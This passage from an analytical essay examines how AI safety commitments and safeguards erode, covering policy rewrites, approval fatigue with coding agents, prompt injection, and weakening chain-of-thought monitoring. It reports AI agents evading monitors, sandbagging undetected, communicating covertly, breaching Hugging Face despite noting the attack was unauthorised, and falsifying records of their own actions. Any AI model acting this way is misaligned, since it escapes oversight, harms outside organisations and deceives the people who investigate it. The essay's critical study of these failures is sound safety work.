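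The policy that replaced it in February 2026 promises delays in only two situations, both involving what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they are safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them.

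This reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, it is obliged to stop only if it has evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The old policy already had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, and the rewrite made that exception the general rule.

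Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

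The last reason explains less than it seems to, because the old policy already called for a pause if a safeguard was impossible, until it became possible. Difficult safeguards might have made that pause long, and Anthropic would not promise to accept a long pause because of competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

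Anthropic's best argument is that if a careful developer stops and the others do not, the world may end up no safer, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research and influence the rest. The argument depends on how far behind the rivals are and on whether a pause would persuade anyone to follow. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before facing the full consequences of keeping it.

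Rasmussen's cost gradient fits this decision better than Vaughan's normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers came to believe that damaged O-rings were acceptable, whereas Anthropic still recommends a list of strong safeguards for the whole industry but no longer promises to meet the full list alone. Its opinion of the danger seems to have changed much less than its opinion of what it could do about it under commercial pressure. Kaplan described that pressure himself, so readers need not infer it from the change it is supposed to explain.

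Commercial pressure also threatened the reliability of Anthropic's capability tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a test result can stop a company's main product, whoever runs the test will feel the company's commercial pressure. A weaker promise might therefore lead to more honest testing, though it would commit the company to doing less when the results are bad.

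Anthropic considered the alternative of keeping the pledge but defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, and decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have been much closer to drift, because the pledge would have looked the same from outside while protecting people less.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more like drift. In 2025 the policy had two levels. The lower level was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which would require tighter security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. The upper level was progress at twice the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

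According to its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged on 10 February 2026 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later the rewritten policy came into force without the entry-level threshold. In the July version, either the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Previously, the comparison was with an average rate.

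In July Anthropic also settled whether its threshold is crossed when AI does much of the work but overall progress does not speed up. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old rate and AI tools doubled it back, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though researchers would depend heavily on the tools. It explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not a sign of this.

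Each of these steps is defensible, and Anthropic still reports regularly on the risk of misaligned models. But the definition of "highly capable" depends on this threshold, so raising it also postpones the remaining promises to delay and the requirement for an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. The April changes are "mostly clarificatory" according to the log, which has no entry comparing the July threshold with the May 2025 one. Anthropic moved the standard while the evidence was getting closer to it, as NASA did with its O-rings.

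Publication makes drift easier to spot than it was at NASA, but a reader has to compare versions that are far apart. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy in the first 29 months, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Small edits can pass unnoticed at that rate. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but the 2026 wording also allows publication on the same day. The change log does not list this edit. The edit is minor, but outsiders are no longer guaranteed a chance to object in advance.

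### Rules that met a release date

The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Presenting its findings, Gallagher makes the broader accusation that when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way".

Its main case against OpenAI is GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as "high" in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argues that under the Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

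OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the rule had a serious weakness because nobody could establish when it applied, so the company had to decide what to assume. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. OpenAI made the opposite assumption about autonomy, which let it release the model without meeting the disputed requirement.

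In August 2025 xAI adopted a clearer rule, that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming. A week is too short for gradual erosion, so this looks more like xAI overriding or narrowing its rule as soon as it became inconvenient.

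These cases support the claim that companies can interpret their own rules in favour of a release and that no independent body can stop them. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the Midas Project looks for violations and does not compare them with the releases where a company kept its commitments. Anthropic, for example, applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, although building the necessary filters took considerable work.

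New laws have given the companies a reason to write a second set of rules. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published its own document in May, while describing the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The more detailed promises can therefore remain voluntary, and a company can revise them without changing its legal obligations.

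### How much time testing gets

A company can also weaken a safeguard by leaving too little time for it. The clearest dated change came in October 2024, when Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six and admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It said the extra days had produced better tests and the old interval encouraged hurried work. A three-day delay alone would not justify three more months, so the case for the change depends on whether the tests became more thorough.

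The interval measures how often a company tests, not how long testers have before a release. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a target for finishing tests, ideally within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, but no minimum time for testing.

A fixed interval can also protect less as AI improves faster. With tests every six months, a model's abilities grow twofold between tests if they double every six months, but 2.8-fold if they double every four. Alaska Airlines had a similar problem when it scheduled maintenance by the calendar while flying its aircraft more. Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against this with a second trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method. The 2026 policy instead requires an extra risk analysis when Anthropic decides that a newly released model is "significantly more capable", but sets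 no numerical threshold for this.

Some tests are too slow for the pace of releases. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models helped people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and the company noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, where its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, the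 public had access to the new model for seven days before seeing an evaluation, although Google may have tested it privately.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 both companies started to hold models back. OpenAI began after July, when its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its caution to that incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused some of Astra's later training for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was also revising the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about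 20% to computing costs.

A second pause followed a second incident, which *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates to 20 September. In separate incidents, Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during tests. In August the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

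The leaders' public calls for restraint also came after these events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. We would expect this order from Rasmussen's theory, because the attack on Hugging Face publicly exposed a weakness in OpenAI's isolation of its models.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had authorised. Testing stopped a planned release before the model could cause harm, although OpenAI had strong reasons to be more careful than it would have been a year earlier.

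Anthropic had also accepted some costs before July. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says Amodei answered a critic by listing expensive safety decisions, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic no choice.

### Since October

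In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* a delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is the best evidence that a developer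 will slow down without an accident of its own, although it came only four months after the summer's incidents.

The written rules may have contributed to the delay. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written, editor-reviewed article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before listing its shares. The listing gave Anthropic new shareholders to satisfy, but they did not obviously object to the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the shares were up 8% when the news came out, though a share price can rise for many reasons.

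Anthropic has also kept at least one non-binding commitment. The 2026 policy replaced some binding requirements with public goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's filters that worked at least as well as its public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Meeting a research goal is easier than delaying a profitable model, so this is only mild evidence that voluntary targets work.

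Developers have also continued to release dangerous models. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "critical", and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports plans to extend access to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks. In 2023 OpenAI set its limit for release at "medium". The comparison is rough, because the meaning of the levels and the way they account for safeguards may have changed since then. Restricted access is a safeguard, and the researchers who used the model found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. But the case for release now depends on how well OpenAI vets its customers, and vetting will get harder each time the group expands.

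The drug companies that Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler studied also became more careful after a serious error, but their caution faded with time. Five months is too short to tell whether AI developers' caution will fade too. A useful sign would be whether OpenAI keeps paying for its extra monitoring after a long period without an incident, when the cost is just as high but the benefit is harder to see.

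RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, from early December, describes OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. Anthropic's Amodei wants legislation with a similar purpose. Anthropic said in February that it was promising less on its own because there was no collective commitment, and both companies are now in effect asking for one.

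## How AI safeguards weaken in everyday use

When a company loosens a published rule, anyone can compare the old version with the new one. But when a programmer stops reading the approval requests on her screen, no document changes, and her employer's policy still requires a person to approve every action.

Programmers are worth studying because many now use coding agents, AI systems that write software, run commands, read files and install packages on the user's computer. People may stop checking what these agents do, or get used to a known weakness because it has not yet done much harm. Training a new model can also weaken a safeguard as a side effect, or the safeguard can stay the same while the models it guards against improve.

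### Approval becomes a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users can turn off an agent's approval requests, and experienced users do so more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. That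 works for mistakes that develop slowly, but a user has no time to interrupt a command that deletes a database in a second.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just be setting up the product the way they like. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case the average could rise without anyone becoming less careful.

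An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured people's attention to approval requests. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

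The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the people who already clicked fastest. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work than in the test for this to be a good barrier.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use, which proves little because most requests are harmless. A more worrying finding is that, as of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a request. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, in effect allow almost anything. Such a rule resembles the flowerpot that held the pool gate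 open, because a user may write it to get through one tedious afternoon, but it also applies to every later task.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

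In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and have more requests to answer. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether their habits had changed, and its sample was not representative.

Rasmussen's effort gradient is a likely cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and links 80 of them to users who had approved all actions in advance to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not judge it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They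 list time pressure among the things that determine how closely people check an agent, and warn software designers that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than a settled preference.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation's agents attempt 100 risky actions a day and careful review catches 95% of them, so 5 pass. If the reviewers then start approving 40 of the 100 without reading them, they catch 57 of the remaining 60, and 43 pass. An auditor who tested the reviewers only on the requests they do read would still find that they catch 95% of risky actions.

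### Replacing a barrier that has already weakened

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, an automated check, the default for Claude Code. It approves actions that look safe and blocks those that look destructive or outside the user's intentions. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers had faced.

Replacing routine human approval with auto mode was an open decision rather than drift, since Anthropic compared the two and published the comparison. But it measured human review as people practised it, after fatigue had weakened it, and a reviewer who caught 95% would have done better than auto mode.

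A company could keep both checks, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it would gain little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so adding their inattentive approval would have cut the misses to 110. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. They were evidently even less likely than usual to notice the commands that got past the software.

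### A known weakness without a known disaster

An agent that reads a web page, an email or a file may follow instructions hidden there, which security researchers call prompt injection. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to this problem in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The programmer Simon Willison recommended the essay on his blog because it addressed his worry about whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm (Willison, 2025).

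Suppose a company connects an agent to its email, knowing that a message could hijack it. Nothing bad happens for six months, so the company connects the agent to its payment system too. NASA reasoned similarly about the O-rings, but the company has even weaker evidence of safety. Every shuttle launch tested the joint by putting it under pressure, whereas six months without an incident don't test the agent if no attacker has tried to hijack it.

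Deliberate attacks are a better test of safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, paid a company called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the model had full access to the computer, and 5.8% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results came out.

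A safeguard with a perfect test score may still have a weakness. If all 720 attack attempts failed independently, the method applied earlier to the shuttle's 24 safe flights rules out success rates above about 0.4%. But ten tries of the same attack are not independent, and if only the 72 different attacks count, the limit rises to about 4%. An attack that works once in 250 tries may never affect a particular user, but it could harm many people if attackers use it against a popular product.

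It is harder to say whether the industry has *normalized* this weakness. Anthropic states openly that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A company that measures a weakness, publishes the result and adds defences has not obviously lowered its standard. Vaughan used NASA's records to show that engineers came to accept damage the original design did not allow. To show the same for prompt injection, a researcher would need to know what attack success rate companies considered acceptable each year, and whether it rose as time passed without incidents. Without such a record, Rehberger's warning is plausible but not established.

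### When nobody decides to weaken a safeguard

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use a second AI system to check this *chain of thought* for signs of cheating or sabotage. The safeguard depends on the reasoning being informative, which developers cannot directly ensure. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

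On 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitoring had become a weaker safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. The monitors also had less evidence to use when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that its standard evaluations showed a decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models.

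OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If those flags depend partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be an illusion, because a monitor that detects half as much would also raise half as many flags about a model that behaved as before. A falling number of incident reports can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's other tests make it unlikely that weaker detection explains the whole drop.

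OpenAI calls preserving this safeguard a core goal of its research, so it presumably did not set out to weaken it, but it may have made a choice that had this side effect. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses the model's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so that more of the work can happen before the model writes anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that the technique would become normal and that other companies would take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. If the design did contribute, the safeguard weakened as a by-product of a decision about efficiency, much as Alaska Airlines' greasing did when the airline spaced out its A checks.

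OpenAI openly decided to release a less monitorable model, though the weakening itself was not an open decision. It measured the change, published it and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools outside the company. But wider monitoring does not make the model's reasoning more informative, and OpenAI says it needs methods that do not depend on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it.

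Training can also weaken a model's own restraint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. As training went on, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and communicated with other agents without permission. Training then reinforced the probing, probably because it sometimes helped agents score well.

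Nobody at OpenAI intended to reward rule-breaking, but the reward pushed behavior in that direction, much as saving time encourages a maintenance worker to leave a backup pump disconnected. OpenAI found the trend only when it reviewed the run after the attack.

A model may also stray further within a single long task. OpenAI found that some agents tried strategies that were riskier and further outside their instructions as they put more reasoning into a problem. This decline is not inevitable, since OpenAI also says Astra resists attempts to talk it out of its rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even over longer sessions.

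### Stronger models behind the same safeguards

In Rasmussen's diagram, work moves toward the boundary of safe performance, but with AI the boundary can also move closer to the work when the model changes. A test environment that reliably contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if staff run it exactly as before. Leveson describes a similar problem with pacemaker controls when doctors began giving the devices to children.

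More risky actions also pass when agents do more work. If the agents in the invented example become ten times as busy and people's habits stay the same, so that they still read 60% of the requests, 430 risky actions pass each day instead of 43. If people have time to read only 60 requests a day, as before, 943 pass.

The table extends the example to the checks that Anthropic tested. Its commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones might well pass more often.

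| Check | Passing at 100 risky actions a day | Passing at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything and catch 95% | 5 | 50 |
| People leave 40% unread | 43 | 430 |
| Anthropic's testers | 86 | 864 |
| Auto mode | 11 | 110 |

Auto mode is nearly eight times better than the testers at the same volume, but at ten times the volume it lets through a larger number of dangerous commands than the testers did at the original volume. Rasmussen expected people to use up safety improvements in this way. Anthropic advertises auto mode partly by saying that agents can work alone for longer, and says its business users submit about 25% more code changes with it. An increase of that size uses up only a small part of the safety gain.

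Better models may also find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it based the isolation around its tests on its "understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI had tested this isolation, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in the supporting software. In its lessons for other companies, OpenAI recommends continual testing because security gaps often come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". This describes drift well, though OpenAI does not say that such changes caused the July attack.

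### How well drift explains the summer of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without open internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

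Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The table lists the main ones, as OpenAI describes them. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
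| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

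The response on 27 June comes closest to normalization of deviance. Staff knew that agents were behaving in a way nobody had planned but let the test continue. However, a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking is ambiguous in much the way Vaughan describes. An investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless to judge the decision fairly. Calling it drift would also require evidence that the same staff would have stopped such a test a year earlier.

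The evidence is better for what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. On 27 June responders already knew that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed. They had reason to see a damaged service that needed repair, but not a pattern of agents working together against their instructions. OpenAI concedes it escalated warnings poorly. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have".

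These tests lacked two important safeguards, but it is doubtful that the safeguards had lapsed, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the tests once had them and gradually lost them. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but had not extended this monitoring to the tests. It had also left out the protections that customers' models have, partly to measure what the models could do without them.

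OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which it improved using what it learned from the attack, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

Some of the causes were mistakes or poor choices in how OpenAI set up the tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. METR explains that many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and that these agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. Many separate jobs also shared one login to the internal service. A faulty task or a shared login can exist from the first day, without any safeguard having eroded.

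Anthropic's models also breached three outside organisations during tests that year. If companies with different staff and procedures have similar failures at around the same time, the cause is more likely to be that models had become too capable for their controls than that discipline had slipped at one company. But both companies were under commercial pressure, so Rasmussen's explanation is still possible.

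The evidence about OpenAI's organisation comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's three investigators spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, took testimony from engineers and managers about what they had known before the *Challenger* launch.

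### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between greasings over more than a decade while flying the same type of aircraft. OpenAI began training the model behind the Hugging Face attack in May or June 2026 and stopped all training and use of it on 25 July. Working practices around a single model may not have time to drift in the way Dekker describes.

People keep their habits and settings when a new model replaces the old one. A programmer who wrote a standing rule for one version of an agent may still use it with the next, although the new version can do more and may fail differently. An airline mechanic gains experience with a machine that stays much the same, but a long safe record with AI may come mostly from models that nobody uses any more.

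Aviation accidents of the kind Dekker studied, such as a crash caused by a worn nut, also involve no opponent. An attacker trying to get past AI safeguards can look for the company with the weakest check and try again after each failure. If a filter blocks 95% of attacks and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. A barrier's average failure rate can therefore greatly understate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

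An AI system can also act against its own safeguards. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then joined in. One had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents refused to take part. This looks a little like a group of people getting used to breaking a rule, but it happened within days, among copies of two models that had no budgets or careers to protect. Theories of drift are based on studies of people in organisations, and researchers would need separate evidence before applying them to groups of AI agents.

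Unlike the worn nut that the NTSB examined after Flight 261, AI agents can tamper with the evidence that an investigation depends on. METR found that agents had tried to change the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would check how they got their answers. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. The investigators also had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to review, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

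## Ways to detect drift and hold safeguards in place

METR's investigators started from an attack and worked backwards, as accident investigators usually do. To catch drift earlier, somebody has to notice, while nothing is going wrong, that protection has weakened, and then persuade somebody else to pay for restoring it. Most countermeasures help with only one of these tasks. They also take time and money, so the pressures that weaken a barrier can weaken the countermeasure too.

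### Measuring the remaining margin

An organisation that only counts incidents learns little about its safety margin until the margin has gone. A margin indicator measures how much protection is left. Alaska Airlines had such an indicator in the end play of its jackscrews. More than two years before the crash, mechanics knew from it how far the thread had worn.

Suppose a filter on an AI model catches 95% of attacks and ten serious attacks reach it each year (the figures are invented). If the filter weakens until it catches only 86%, the chance of a year without a successful attack falls from about 60% to 22%. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that the filter still works as well as it did. The company can look for the decline without harming anyone by running 1,000 test attacks, of which about 140 would now get through, up from about 50.

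Margin indicators counteract the false reassurance people take from success. There is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents, partly because prevented accidents leave no accident reports to study. The histories mostly show people using indicators badly. Alaska Airlines' mechanics did not have to record readings within the limit, and NASA measured how deeply its O-rings had eroded but needed to know how fast a cold ring would seal.

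### A baseline that moves

People can also track the right indicator but compare it with the wrong baseline. Suppose the filter starts at 95% and loses 0.9 percentage points with each new model release. One team sets an alarm for a 1-point drop from the previous release, and another sets one for a 2-point drop from the original level.

| Release | Catch rate | Loss since the previous release | Loss since the start |
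|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 94.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 93.2% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 92.3% | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 86.0% | 0.9 | 9.0 |

The alarm that compares each release with the one before never sounds, although nearly three times as many attacks get through by the tenth release. The alarm that compares each release with the original level sounds at the third release, even though its threshold allows a larger loss. NASA's engineers in effect used the first kind of alarm, because they judged the damage on each flight against damage they had already accepted.

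The better alarm can also fail if someone resets the baseline. A company that resets it every two releases will never record a loss of more than 1.8 points. A ban on resets would be too strict, since there may be a good reason for each one, such as a redesigned filter. But the company can keep the first figure on the chart and require someone outside the product team to approve each reset.

Chance also affects the results. With 1,000 new test attacks at each release, an unchanged filter's score would drop by a percentage point or more about one time in six. Staff who investigate several of these false alarms will be tempted to widen the limit. Reusing the same attacks makes the comparison steadier, but the test then goes out of date.

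Suppose the filter still catches 95% of the old attacks but only 60% of a new kind. Once the new kind makes up half of all real attacks, the filter catches 77.5% overall, while the old test still shows 95%. The company therefore has to update the test set as the model and its attackers change. It can also run the original filter on the new attacks to keep a comparison with the past. If the original and current filters both do badly, the filter hasn't deteriorated, but protection has declined and should still trigger an alarm.

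OpenAI has started to build tests that get harder as its models improve. Its November account of how it manages risk says that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its research systems and reach the internet. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, since a model that behaves well only during tests would make the results misleading. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from such results about settings outside the test.

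An industry-wide margin indicator is further off. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI capabilities would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' scores, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

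### Testing barriers before they are needed

Regular tests counter a different mechanism, in which a barrier's failure goes unnoticed because there are other barriers behind it. More frequent tests shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed, and with several barriers the benefit multiplies. The test has to exercise the barrier itself. In October David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left the company and wrote in The Atlantic that its safety culture was broken. His examples included a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

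A month later OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that must authorise every request a research job makes to a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests, so a fault interrupts research and people notice. This is a good design against drift, because an ordinary stop button can be broken for months without anyone knowing.

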